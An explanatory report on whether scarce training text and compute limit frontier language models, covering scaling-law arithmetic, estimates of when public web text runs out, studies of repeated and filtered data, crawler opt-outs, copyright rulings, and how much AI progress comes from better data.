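# Data and computing as limits on AI development, and whether delaying data centers slows frontier AI

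## How data, computing and data centers limit an AI model

A large language model, the kind of artificial intelligence (AI) behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a computer program whose behavior comes from training rather than from rules written by a programmer. Training requires very large amounts of data and compute. Training data is the text, code, images, demonstrations and tasks from which the model learns. Compute is the amount of calculation available or used, which engineers count in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. Specialized chips do these calculations in data centers, buildings that supply the chips with electricity and cooling.

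A data center also needs land, a grid connection and permission to build. People in the United States increasingly object to having one nearby, and some local governments have rejected projects or passed moratoriums, which temporarily halt approvals or construction. Whether this slows the development of frontier models, the most capable at a given time, is a separate question from whether it benefits the town. People can assume that it does slow AI whether they hope for that outcome or fear it. City Journal, the magazine of the Manhattan Institute, a free-market think tank, predicts that blocking data centers would slow scientific progress and make computing more expensive, but it doesn't test that claim.

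### From text to a working model

Developers first cut text into tokens, units of roughly three quarters of an English word. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024) gives a figure of about 0.8 words per token. The model consists of parameters, adjustable numbers that together determine which token it predicts next. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, had 175 billion of them.

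In pretraining, the first stage, the model learns to predict a very large body of text. It gives a probability to every possible next token, and the training program compares this with the token that actually follows, then adjusts the parameters slightly to make that token more likely. Success is measured by the loss, which Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model is shown the first three words, and its loss on "chocolate" is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave that word. The overall loss is the average over all tokens, and lower is better. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69; at one in seven, the loss would be about 1.95. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argues that most other techniques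 in modern AI only harness the intelligence that pretraining produces.

In reinforcement learning (RL), which comes later, the model attempts tasks, an automatic check scores the result, and training makes whatever led to success more likely. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, says this stage teaches skills such as solving science problems and writing code. RL does not work well from a blank start, because a model that knows nothing almost never succeeds and so gets almost no reward to learn from. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, studied how RL depends on pretraining. They pretrained small models on human chess games, showed them worked solutions, then set them puzzles and rewarded them only if every move was right. The lower a model's pretraining loss, the better it did after RL. For one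 small model, the best share of compute for RL rose from 5% to 32% as total compute grew. Chess puzzles are very different from frontier work, but the team also trained a language model on mathematical text and found the same link between longer pretraining and better results after RL.

Serving, also called inference, means running the finished model for its users. Each token of an answer takes another pass through the parameters.

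Pretraining, RL and serving all happen in data centers but have different requirements. Pretraining uses thousands of chips on one job for weeks, and the chips must exchange results constantly, so it favors very large sites or sites with fast links between them. Serving consists of millions of separate requests that scattered data centers can answer independently. RL alternates between generating attempts, which is much like serving, and updating the model's parameters. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes pretraining as particularly sensitive to policies on access to compute or training data. It adds that preparing data and some later training still take a great deal of human labor.

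### Training data are not data centers

The word "data" in "data center" causes confusion, because AI companies need these buildings for arithmetic and hardly at all for storing text. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that a token takes up about four bytes of plain text, so a trillion tokens take up about four terabytes and fit on an ordinary hard drive.

Data and compute can therefore run short separately. A court that bars developers from using a publisher's archive takes away training data but no compute, whereas a county that refuses a building permit for a data center directly limits only compute. But compute can also produce some training data, because developers now use models to generate attempts at RL tasks and to write or rewrite training data, which is then called synthetic data. Which shortage matters more depends heavily on how well synthetic data can replace human writing.

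### When an input binds

A binding constraint is the input whose increase would raise output most, because the others cannot make up for its scarcity. For pretraining there is a well-known formula that gives this idea numbers. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text and fitted the results to a scaling law:

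L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the loss, N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and the other letters are fitted constants. E is the loss that would remain however large N and D became, because no reader could predict every next word of human writing. A/N^a is the loss added because the model is too small to hold all the patterns in the text, and B/D^b is the loss added because it has seen too little text. The first of these terms shrinks as N grows and the second as D grows, both more and more slowly.

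A second rule, C = 6ND, estimates the compute (C) needed to train a model with N parameters on D tokens. Each token requires about six operations per parameter, two to make the prediction and four to work out the adjustment. With a fixed compute budget, a developer who trains a bigger model has to train it on fewer tokens.

Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 1 trillion tokens takes 6 × 10^23 FLOP, close to the compute used for Gopher, a large model of that period. The constants Hoffmann and colleagues printed (E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34, b = 0.28) give a loss of 1.943. Ten times the parameters would lower it by about 0.04, and ten times the tokens by about 0.085. Both changes multiply the compute by ten, but the extra text gives about twice the improvement, so data is the tighter limit here. Even a model of unlimited size trained on the same trillion tokens would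 have a higher loss than the original model trained on ten times the text.

These seemingly small differences can be read as changes in how many equally likely tokens the model is in effect guessing among. That number is 7.0 at the start, 6.7 with more parameters and 6.4 with more text.

In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues applied this lesson by training Chinchilla with the same amount of compute as Gopher, but with a smaller model and more data. Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, while Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion. Chinchilla did better on a wide range of tests and needed far less compute to run.

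The constants, however, were wrong. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) rebuilt 240 of the original data points from a published graph and found that the fitting program had stopped too early. Rounding in the original paper added to the error. The new constants change the example substantially.

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Loss, 2022 constants | Loss, 2024 constants |
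|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 100 billion | 1 trillion | 1.943 | 1.974 |
| Ten times the parameters | 1 trillion | 1 trillion | 1.903 | 1.935 |
| Ten times the tokens | 100 billion | 10 trillion | 1.858 | 1.926 |
| Unlimited parameters | no limit | 1 trillion | 1.869 | 1.902 |

Adding text still lowers the loss more than adding parameters, by 0.048 compared with 0.040, but the two are now nearly equal, and unlimited parameters would lower it more than ten times the tokens. At 2 trillion tokens, unlimited parameters and ten times the tokens would lower the loss by about the same amount. That is 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio used to train Chinchilla and the one that gives the lowest loss for a given amount of compute.

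Frontier developers have since deliberately gone far past that ratio. They overtrain their models, using more tokens than would give the best result for the training compute, so that the models take less compute to run. Patel and Han (2026) write in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* that frontier models are up to 100 times overtrained by the Chinchilla standard, which saves compute in reinforcement learning and serving. For the model in the example, that would mean roughly 200 trillion tokens. Under the 2024 formula, another tenfold increase in text would then lower the loss by only 0.007, compared with 0.040 for more parameters. This suggests that the shortage has moved from text to compute, since a bigger model takes more compute both to train and to run.

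The arithmetic assumes that every token is new to the model, which may no longer be true. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues, 2026) argues that good data is now the bottleneck rather than compute, because compute is growing faster than the supply of high-quality text. In the paper's experiments on small models, each further repetition of the same text did more damage than the last, until another pass made the model worse. Villalobos and colleagues expected developers to use up the public stock of human text between 2026 and 2032, which would make repetition hard to avoid.

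The formula is useful for showing what it means for an input to limit a model, but it cannot establish which input limits frontier models in 2026. It was fitted to data from runs of at most 500 billion tokens, so even the example's starting point is an extrapolation. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) reports that the formula generally fits worse than standard machine-learning methods and has no theoretical basis.

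It also stops at the end of pretraining. OpenAI's GPT-4o and its later reasoning model o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, a gain that Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes largely to RL. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) interprets the company's figures as showing that nearly all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came after pretraining. Pretraining progress has since sped up. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards. (OpenAI measures this loss on its own code, so the numbers are not directly comparable with those in the table.) Among open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download,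 capability at an unchanged pretraining loss still rose 52% as fast as at the open-weight frontier, according to Ivanov in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*. A developer could run short of fresh text for pretraining and still have plenty of room to improve its models through RL, where good tasks, reliable checks and compute are scarce.

### Lost capacity, slower growth and lost service

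The largest training runs probably passed 10^26 FLOP in 2025, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. If one chip sustains 400 trillion operations a second, 100,000 chips would finish a run of 10^26 FLOP in 29 days, and 50,000 chips could still finish it in 58. A shortage of data centers therefore mostly delays training, and the length of the delay depends on the kind of shortage.

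The effect of blocked data centers on the pace of AI depends heavily on whether they reduce computing capacity once or slow its growth. If an AI company's capacity doubles every year and a refused project removes a tenth of it once, the company reaches every later level of capacity about eight weeks late, provided growth then continues as before. If opposition instead slows building everywhere, so that each doubling takes fifteen months, the company is three months behind after one doubling and a year behind after four, and the gap keeps widening. News reports of megawatts blocked or delayed do not distinguish between these cases.

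The effect of a chip shortage on frontier AI depends partly on whether the missing chips would have been used to train models or serve users. Serving takes about two operations per parameter for each token, a third of the compute needed to train on it. The example model would therefore use as much compute to generate 3 trillion tokens for users as it did in all of its pretraining. A popular product can use more compute for serving than for training. A company short of chips can raise prices or limit customers' use while training its next model on schedule, which reduces useful service without delaying frontier development. It can instead maintain service and delay research. Serving revenue helps pay for later training, so a long restriction on service may eventually slow frontier development too.

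### The argument in five links

The claim that blocking data centers slows frontier AI is really a chain of claims, and it needs all of them.

1. Better capabilities need more training data and more compute.
2. More compute needs new data centers.
3. Local opposition delays data centers.
4. Companies do not replace the delayed capacity somewhere else.
5. With less compute, capabilities arrive later.

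The links between delaying data centers and slowing frontier AI are plausible, but each can fail. Algorithmic progress, which means reaching the same capability with less compute through better methods or, on some definitions, better data, makes capability less dependent on compute. Companies can also add compute without a new site by installing newer chips in an existing building. If a project had no prospect of a grid connection, losing a council vote didn't delay it. A developer rejected by one county can try the next county or another country, and an AI company can rent capacity in a data center that has already been built.

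Partial failures in the chain from delayed data centers to slower frontier AI matter as much as complete ones, because each reduces the final effect. In the earlier example, a company loses a tenth of its capacity and falls eight weeks behind. If it makes up half of the loss at other sites, the lag is just under four weeks. If it then covers the remaining shortfall with computing it would have used to serve customers, the next frontier model comes out on time, but customers have to wait.

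## How much human writing is left to train on, and who may use it

In June 2024, Villalobos and colleagues forecast that AI developers would use up the public stock of human text between 2026 and 2032. They combined an estimate of how much usable text exists with a projection of how fast training sets grow. Several developers have since disclosed the size of their training sets, so the projection can now be checked, and newer experiments on repeated text test part of the estimate. Separately, developers may not be allowed to use some of the text that exists.

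### Measuring the stock

The team estimated the amount of text on the web from samples, because nobody has counted it. They started with the pages that search engines list, called the indexed web, and used Google's index to represent them. They estimated that the index holds 250 billion pages, though the true number could be anywhere from 100 billion to 1.2 trillion. They took the average page length, about 7,000 bytes of plain text, from Common Crawl, a free archive of the web from which most open training sets derive. At four bytes per token, these central estimates give about 440 trillion tokens. A simulation that allowed for the uncertainty in each number gave a median of 510 trillion and a 95% interval from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. Most of that spread comes from uncertainty about the number of pages.

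As a cross-check, the team estimated that internet users uploaded between 180 trillion and 500 trillion tokens of text in 2024 and have posted about 3,100 trillion in total. That total includes closed platforms that search engines barely reach, so it is an upper bound on the size of the indexed web.

Much of the indexed web is of little use for training. Earlier experiments had found that models often do better when trained on a selected fraction of crawled text, in one case about a tenth. Villalobos and colleagues judged that a developer could use between 10% and 40% of web text, after removing duplicates, without making the model much worse. They then raised the figure because a model can train on the same text more than once. Research at the time suggested that repetition could increase a dataset's effective size 3 to 15 times. They lowered the top of that range to 5 because the largest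 gains would take a wasteful number of passes.

If a fifth of the text is usable and repeating it in training multiplies its effective size by four, both near the middle of their ranges, 510 trillion tokens become about 400 trillion, the paper's figure. Villalobos and colleagues' summary on the website of Epoch AI, the research institute behind the work, gives 300 trillion, with a 90% interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. The difference between the two figures is small compared with the uncertainty. More importantly, both already include repetition, so the distinct, usable text behind them is only about 75 trillion to 100 trillion tokens.

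### Checking the forecast against disclosed training sets

In 2024 the largest training sets held around 10 trillion tokens, and they had been growing by a factor of 2.4 a year. The stock of text grows by 10% a year at most. Villalobos and colleagues averaged two projections of demand. One continued the historical trend, and the other derived dataset sizes from expected computing budgets and slowed down after about 2030. Their median estimate for when a single training run would use the whole stock was 2028, with an 80% interval from 2026 to 2032.

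The median forecast has held up well so far. On the historical trend, the largest training sets would have reached 24 trillion tokens in 2025 and 58 trillion in 2026, and disclosed figures have stayed somewhat below that. Kimi Team's *Kimi K2* (2025) reports 15.5 trillion tokens for a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Its competitor DeepSeek (2026) trained V4-Pro on 33 trillion in 2026, and DeepSeek (2026) reports 45 trillion for V4.1-Flash, which followed in September. If training sets grew from there by a factor of 2.4 a year, they would reach 300 trillion tokens in late 2028. They would exhaust a stock of 100 trillion in the summer of 2027 and a stock of 1,000 trillion in the spring of 2030.

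The comparison is rough. About an eighth of the tokens for V4.1-Flash come from material that mixes images with text, and the company uses some of its data more than once. Token counts also depend on how a developer splits text into tokens. *Motif 3* (2026), a report on another recent model, gives a training set of 12.5 trillion tokens but estimates that the same text would come to more than 15 trillion under other developers' methods. All of these are open-weight models from developers with much less compute than the leaders. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic generally don't disclose the size of their training sets, so the published figures probably understate how much data the largest runs use.

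### How large a training run the stock can feed

Another way to date the exhaustion of text is to ask how much compute it would take to use it all once. If a developer uses r tokens for each parameter, then N = D/r, and the earlier rule for compute, C = 6ND, becomes

C = 6D²/r

At 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio of Chinchilla, 300 trillion tokens are enough for a model of 15 trillion parameters and a run of 2.7 × 10^28 FLOP. A developer who overtrains fivefold, at 100 tokens per parameter, uses up the same text with 3 trillion parameters and 5.4 × 10^27 FLOP. At a hundredfold, or 2,000 tokens per parameter, the text is gone after 2.7 × 10^26 FLOP, with a model of only 150 billion parameters. (The summary by Villalobos and colleagues gives 5 × 10^28 FLOP for the first of these cases, which fits the paper's 400 trillion tokens. Because compute grows with the square of the text, a third more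 text allows nearly 80% more compute.)

Epoch AI lists xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. It also finds that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year. At that rate, the largest runs passed the hundredfold limit by mid-2025 and would reach the fivefold limit around the start of 2027 and the Chinchilla limit a year later. When the largest runs reach the limit of available human writing therefore depends almost entirely on how heavily frontier developers overtrain.

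It also depends heavily on whether one counts all of a model's parameters or only the active ones. Most large models now use a mixture-of-experts design, in which each token passes through only a few of the model's many specialized blocks. The parameters in those few blocks are the active ones. They determine the compute, so they are the N in the formula above, but the model can store patterns in all of its parameters.

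| Model | Training tokens | Parameters, total and active | Tokens per total parameter | Tokens per active parameter | Compute at which a run in the same proportions would use 300 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 | 15.5 trillion | 1 trillion, 32 billion | 16 | 484 | 1.1 × 10^27 FLOP |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 33 trillion | 1.6 trillion, 49 billion | 21 | 673 | 8.0 × 10^26 FLOP |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 32 trillion | 284 billion, 13 billion | 113 | 2,462 | 2.2 × 10^26 FLOP |
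| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 45 trillion | 552 billion, 16 billion | 82 | 2,813 | 1.9 × 10^26 FLOP |

V4-Pro's ratio of training tokens to total parameters matches the Chinchilla ratio almost exactly, but its ratio of tokens to active parameters is 34 times as high. The best ratio for a mixture-of-experts model differs from the one for a model that uses all its parameters on every token, so neither comparison is quite fair. Vladimir Nesov's forum post *model size scaling in 2023 2031* estimates the best ratio at about 240 tokens per active parameter when a model has 30 times as many parameters as it activates, which is close to V4-Pro's proportions. By that estimate, V4-Pro was trained on less than three times the optimal number of tokens. The last column of the table doesn't depend on which ratio is best. A developer who scaled V4-Pro up in the same proportions would use 300 trillion tokens at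 8 × 10^26 FLOP, which is not much more compute than Grok 4 took.

Frontier developers may well use fewer tokens per parameter than DeepSeek does. Training DeepSeek's V4-Pro took about 10^25 FLOP, a fiftieth of the compute used for Grok 4. A company with plenty of text but few chips has good reason to train a modest-sized model on a lot of text. With fifty times the compute, keeping the same ratio of tokens to parameters would require nearly 240 trillion tokens, so a larger model trained on less text becomes more attractive. Nesov guesses that the largest pretraining run of 2026 took about 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP. A run of that size stays within 300 trillion tokens if the developer uses no more than about 415 tokens per active parameter, roughly 21 times the Chinchilla ratio.

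Current practice therefore seems to lie between the fivefold and the hundredfold case, so the developers with the most compute would run out of public text between now and about 2027. Nesov's own calculation is slightly less pessimistic, with enough text for 2026 but a shortfall of 4.5 times in 2028 and 15 times in 2031. Those figures imply about 200 trillion tokens of distinct text, at least twice what Villalobos and colleagues allow. Both estimates are guesses, since the companies don't publish the relevant figures.

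Progress in pretraining would continue after developers had used the whole stock of text. They could keep adding parameters while training on the same text, and Villalobos and colleagues calculate that this could improve models as much as a hundredfold increase in compute would under normal scaling, before the gains level off.

### Training on the same text again

Engineers call one pass through the training text an epoch. In 2023 Muennighoff and colleagues found that up to about four epochs were nearly as good as the same amount of fresh text, after which the gains shrank. Other studies of that period found that repetition did real damage, and more of it in larger models. Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, trained small models of 23 million to 361 million parameters on web text for between 1 and 16 epochs and compared each with models that had gone through fresh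 text once. They define the value of a repeated token as

value = (F − U)/(D − U)

where U is the amount of distinct text, D is the total number of tokens in training, repeats included, and F is the amount of fresh text that would have given the same loss. Suppose a model trains four times on a billion tokens and ends up as good as one trained once on 3 billion. The 3 billion repeated tokens did the work of 2 billion fresh ones, so each was worth two thirds.

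In the second epoch, a repeated token was worth between 0.87 and 1.02 of a fresh one, so little was lost. The average value of repeated tokens fell to half after four or five epochs for models trained on up to 20 tokens per parameter, and after about ten epochs at 300 tokens per parameter. At that average, five epochs on a text are worth three times as much fresh text, and ten epochs are worth five and a half times as much. This is close to the factor of 3 to 5 that Villalobos and colleagues assumed in 2024, so the newer measurements barely change their total.

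Chai and Xiong also explain why earlier studies disagreed about larger models. The harm from repetition depends on the number of extra epochs divided by the amount of distinct text per parameter. If the text grows along with the model, the best number of epochs hardly changes. If the text is fixed, as it would be for a developer who had already collected everything, larger models tolerate less repetition. Among models trained on the same text, the best number of epochs fell from about 15 at 127 million parameters to 4 at 2 billion. With half a billion distinct tokens, the fitted curves put the lowest loss at 164 million parameters and 5.3 epochs, and using more compute for a larger model or more passes raised the loss. Lovelace and colleagues, who measure the harm in much the same way, recommend fewer epochs when compute is plentiful. All of these models are thousands of times smaller than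 a frontier model, so the exact numbers may not carry over.

How a developer repeats text also matters. Training on one portion of the text several times in a row before moving to the next did far more harm than spreading the repeats out. *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (2026) found that drawing a tenth of the training tokens from repeated passages can waste part of the pretraining compute. Developers therefore have to remove accidental copies even when they plan to use the whole collection several times. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) points out that engineers chose most training settings for a single pass and can retune them for many. It compares, for example, keeping text in the same batches on every pass with shuffling it into new ones.

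With unlimited compute, models can learn even more from the same text. Kim, Kotha and colleagues, in *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), used only 200 million tokens and set no limit on compute. They repeated the text, made the models larger, applied stronger regularization (a penalty that discourages a model from memorizing its training data), and trained several models separately and combined their predictions. Together these steps matched the standard method's loss with 5.17 times less data. Running several models for every answer would take much more compute, but a single model an eighth of their combined size, trained to imitate the group, kept 83% of the benefit of combining them. If the gain held for frontier models, it would delay running out of text by almost two years at the 2024 growth rate. However, some of the gain comes from repeating text, which the estimate of 300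 trillion tokens already counts.

The adjustment for quality seems less reliable than the one for repetition. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) trained models on random samples of Common Crawl, both raw and after each of five standard filters, which kept between 2% and 50% of the text. They repeated the text as needed. The smallest models did better on most of the filtered versions than on the raw text. With enough training, models with 330 million parameters or more did better on the raw text than on any filtered version. Adding documents with their words shuffled even improved the larger models, perhaps because related words such as "France" and "Paris" still appeared together. They suggest that a large model can store the bad text separately from the good, but a small one lacks the room.

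This result is not a reason to abandon filters now, because raw text needed more training to outperform filtered text as the sample grew. A model with a billion parameters needed about one epoch on a sample of 670 million tokens but ten on a sample of 10 billion. Extending the pattern to the full collection of 240 trillion tokens, Mohri and colleagues expect raw web text to outperform text selected by one widely used filter at about 10^30 FLOP, two thousand times the compute used for Grok 4. They cite a forecast that the largest training runs will reach 10^29 FLOP by 2030. The rejected text therefore adds to the supply of useful training data only for a developer with far more compute than anyone has today.

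Developers can make do with less text by repeating it, training larger models or filtering it less strictly, but all three methods require more compute. A shortage of human writing therefore makes data centers more valuable to developers, unless they can get better text elsewhere.

Villalobos and colleagues estimate that social media platforms and messaging apps each hold on the order of a quadrillion tokens. Adding this text would delay the shortage by only about a year and a half, and it would mean training on private messages that people never expected to be used this way. The text is also split among competing companies. Paying people to write more is impractical at this scale. The team calculates that 10 million people typing 40 words a minute for eight hours a day would produce 70 trillion words in a year and cost hundreds of billions of dollars in wages. Model-generated text is a more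 practical supplement, especially where a computer can check the result.

### Websites that refuse AI crawlers

The estimate of 300 trillion tokens includes text whose owners object to its use in training. A website can use a file called robots.txt to ask particular crawlers, the programs that visit pages automatically, to avoid some or all of its pages. Crawlers can ignore the request.

Such requests are common on large sites and rare on small ones. *Who sets the consent signal?* (2026) collects the main counts. In 2024, Longpre and colleagues found restrictive rules on 26.5% of the 2,000 domains that contributed the most text to three training sets, but on only 3.4% of domains picked at random from those sets. Another team found in 2025 that 10.6% of the million most popular sites fully blocked GPTBot, which collects text for OpenAI. Among news sites with a robots.txt file, 60.0% of reputable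 sites disallowed at least one AI crawler, compared with 9.1% of sites that spread misinformation. If crawlers obey these rules, the web that remains open to them becomes slightly less reliable.

Some site owners refuse crawlers without giving it much thought. An owner may write the robots.txt file, copy it from somewhere, switch on a setting or accept what the hosting platform supplies. One estimate attributes at least 10% of these files to publishing software and search-optimization tools. This gives a few companies much influence over how much of the web is open. In July 2025 Cloudflare, which delivers and protects pages for a large share of the world's websites, began to block AI crawlers by default for new customers. It also started a trial that lets sites charge crawlers for each page fetched.

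These refusals remove a much smaller share of text than of important sites. In *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025) put the loss at 5% to 7% of tokens in three large web collections in April 2024. They also found that removing every site that refused any of the main AI crawlers as of January 2025 shrank FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, by 8%. At the growth rate of 2024, losing 8% of the stock of public text would make it run out about five weeks sooner, and losing a quarter, about four months sooner.

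Even these figures overstate what most developers lose. Common Crawl respects a refusal only from the day it appears, and its archive goes back to 2008, so a newspaper that blocked crawlers in 2023 still has fifteen years of articles in it. A developer loses 8% only if it applies current refusals to older copies. *Apertus* (2025) describes an open Swiss model whose developers did this and lost more text in English than in other languages. A developer less concerned about refusals can download a ready-made collection. About 70% of the training data for *Motif 3* came from Nemotron, a set of collections that the chip maker Nvidia has made public. Refusals therefore mostly affect new writing and the developers who choose to honor them.

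### What a model loses without the blocked sites

Fan and colleagues tested the effect directly. They trained one model of 1.5 billion parameters on the full FineWeb-Edu collection and an otherwise identical one on the version without the blocked sites. On ten standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, the model trained on everything averaged 42.5% and the other 42.8%. When they also removed 1,158 news publishers, whether or not these had objected, the average was 42.6%.

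One reason is that other websites republish and quote articles, so a publisher's reporting can remain in the training data even if it blocks crawlers from its own site. Documents that shared a run of fifty words with pages from the *New York Times* made up 0.354% of the full collection and 0.267% of the collection without blocked sites.

Removing the blocked sites did make the model worse at facts from tables and lists and at recognizing statements that someone had altered to mislead it. In another experiment, the team took a model trained only on permitted text and trained it further with some of the blocked material added back. Adding back medical sites made a noticeable difference. Medical publishers are among the largest sources that refuse crawlers, and ordinary websites are a poor substitute for research articles.

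These experiments may not generalize to frontier models. Both models in the main comparison trained on 100 billion tokens, and neither came close to running out of text. The comparison therefore measures the effect of removing certain kinds of writing, not the effect of having less writing overall. Results from a single pair of training runs are also noisy. On one of the ten tests, the model with less data scored 5 points higher, which is hard to explain except by chance. A model of 1.5 billion parameters also cannot retain much specialized knowledge, so removing the medical articles might hurt a larger model more.

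### Court rulings and the price of access

A refusal in robots.txt has no clear legal force in the United States. The main legal question there is whether training on copyrighted work counts as fair use, an exception that permits some copying without the owner's consent. Judges gave their first substantial answers in 2025. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup ruled in June that training on books was fair use, and so was scanning printed copies the company had bought, but building a permanent library of pirated copies was not. Anthropic settled the piracy claims for $1.5 billion, about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books.

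Two days after Alsup's decision, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta in *Kadrey v. Meta* because the writers who sued had offered too little evidence that the model hurt the market for their books. But he wrote that training on copyrighted works without permission would be illegal in many circumstances. That February, the court in *Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence* had rejected the defense of a company that used another company's legal summaries to build a rival search tool. The rulings left developers free to train on much of the text they had obtained lawfully but made it expensive to obtain text unlawfully.

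Some developers pay for text in advance. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in 2024 that an agreement between its owner, News Corp, and OpenAI could be worth more than $250 million over five years. Anthropic bought and scanned millions of printed books.

These sums are large for publishers but small for frontier developers. Epoch AI puts the capital cost of the largest AI data center it knows of, which Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, at $35 billion. The settlement over pirated books is about 4% of that. A company that can afford such a data center can also afford to pay for books, but a university or start-up may not be able to. Refusals also cover only a small share of text, and old copies are still in circulation. Together, these facts suggest that restricting access has so far raised frontier developers' costs more than it has slowed them. The most likely exceptions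 are specialized fields such as medicine.

A court could change this by ordering a company to withdraw a model rather than pay compensation. The *New York Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, accusing them of using its articles without permission, and asked for the destruction of models trained on them. Even if a court ordered this, the delay might be modest for a developer with enough chips. Repeating a pretraining run of 10^26 FLOP on 100,000 chips would take about a month, plus the time for reinforcement learning and testing. Those chips would not be available for the next model in the meantime.

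## How much AI progress has come from better data

A developer who cannot find more text can still train on better text. Since 2019, engineers have become much better at extracting writing from web pages, discarding junk and deciding how much of each source to include. Some researchers credit this work with most of what forecasters call algorithmic progress, and the direct evidence for that view comes from small models. The loss records that OpenAI and Anthropic published in late 2026 are partial evidence on a separate question, whether data limits the largest models today.

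### Old models on new data and new models on old data

The most direct test is to train an old model on new data and a new model on old data, with the same compute. Patel and Han did this using a published model recipe and a public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025. A recipe covers the model's architecture (how its parts fit together), the optimizer (the procedure that adjusts its parameters) and many smaller settings. They trained models on different combinations of recipe and text, with compute budgets of up to 10^19 FLOP.

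The recipes range from GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, to the recent open model OLMo-2. The oldest collection is OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The newest, such as UltraFineWeb, start from copies of the whole web. Their makers train a program called a classifier to predict which text will improve a model.

Patel and Han measured performance with OLMES, a set of ten fairly easy benchmarks made up mostly of multiple-choice questions. Loss would have been a poor measure here because a model best predicts the kind of text it has trained on. But benchmark scores are noisier than loss, so Patel and Han repeated runs with different random starting points.

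At the largest budget, switching from the 2019 data to the 2025 data had the same effect as using 12.0 times as much compute, and switching from the 2019 recipe to the 2025 recipe had the same effect as using 3.7 times as much. The two gains were mostly independent, so new data helped an old recipe about as much as a new one. A simple model that adds one effect for the data and one for the recipe explained 88% of the variance in scores. The remaining 12% includes random noise and any real interaction between data and recipe.

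If the gains are independent, they multiply to about 44-fold over six years, or 1.9-fold a year. Data accounts for about two thirds of the total on a logarithmic scale, which is the fair way to divide credit among gains that multiply.

The largest of these runs used 10^19 FLOP, about one fifty-millionth of the compute used to train Grok 4. At the Chinchilla ratio, that is enough to train a model of about 290 million parameters on 5.8 billion tokens, which is less text than OpenWebText contains. The 12-fold gain therefore probably comes from better text rather than more of it. It measures the benefit of careful selection when a developer has plenty of text to choose from.

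Some of the gain may also come from a closer match between the data and the tests. If engineers choose pages that raise a model's test scores, the model will do well on similar tests, but its other abilities may improve less.

Patel and Han doubt that the result carries over to large models. They argue that new recipes mattered more for making large amounts of compute usable than for saving compute. As models and clusters of chips grow, training becomes unstable or too slow to finish, and memory runs out. Mixture-of-experts designs and FlashAttention, a way of doing one of a model's main calculations with less memory traffic, helped developers get past such limits. An experiment at 10^19 FLOP is too small to reach those limits, so it shows little benefit from these inventions.

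They also expect careful selection to matter less in a large model, which has enough capacity to learn from poor text along with good. The filtering experiments of Mohri and colleagues also suggest this. Strict selection also leaves less text, so a heavily overtrained model would have to train on the same text dozens of times.

Both doubts suggest that the experiment overstates the role of data at the frontier. But Patel and Han did not test synthetic data or reinforcement learning tasks, and developers now spend heavily on both. Including them could raise the estimate of data's share of progress again.

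### The progress that compute does not explain

Most estimates of algorithmic progress come from existing models rather than experiments. Researchers collect test scores and release dates for models with known training compute, work out how much of the improvement the extra compute explains, and attribute the rest to better methods or data. Ho reviewed these studies for Epoch AI in February 2026. Ho and colleagues had estimated in 2024 that the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of three each year, and a second study in 2025 estimated a factor of six. Ho's best guess is now a factor of about ten, including all stages of training.

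Over six years, these rates give totals far above what Patel and Han measured.

| Estimate | Gain per year | Gain over six years |
|---|---|---|
| Small-scale experiment, better data | 1.5 | 12 |
| Small-scale experiment, better recipes | 1.2 | 3.7 |
| Small-scale experiment, both | 1.9 | 44 |
| Statistical study of 2024 | 3 | 730 |
| Statistical study of 2025 | 6 | 47,000 |
| Ho's best guess in 2026 | 10 | 1,000,000 |

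The gap may be smaller than it looks because the estimates are uncertain. The 2024 study's 95% interval is 1.5x to 64x a year, which includes the experiment's 1.9x. Ho gives an 80% interval of 2x to 50x for the tenfold guess.

Still, Ho compares GPT-2 with DeepSeek-V3, released almost six years later, and finds their designs too similar to explain a million-fold gain. One explanation is that most of the gain came from better data, and Ho thinks the researcher Beren Millidge has made the best case for this. Developers have moved from barely sorted web pages to heavily processed and often synthetic text, aimed at the tasks they want a model to do well. Surge AI, which supplies training data, had over $1 billion in revenue, and developers would be unlikely to spend that much on data if it made little difference.

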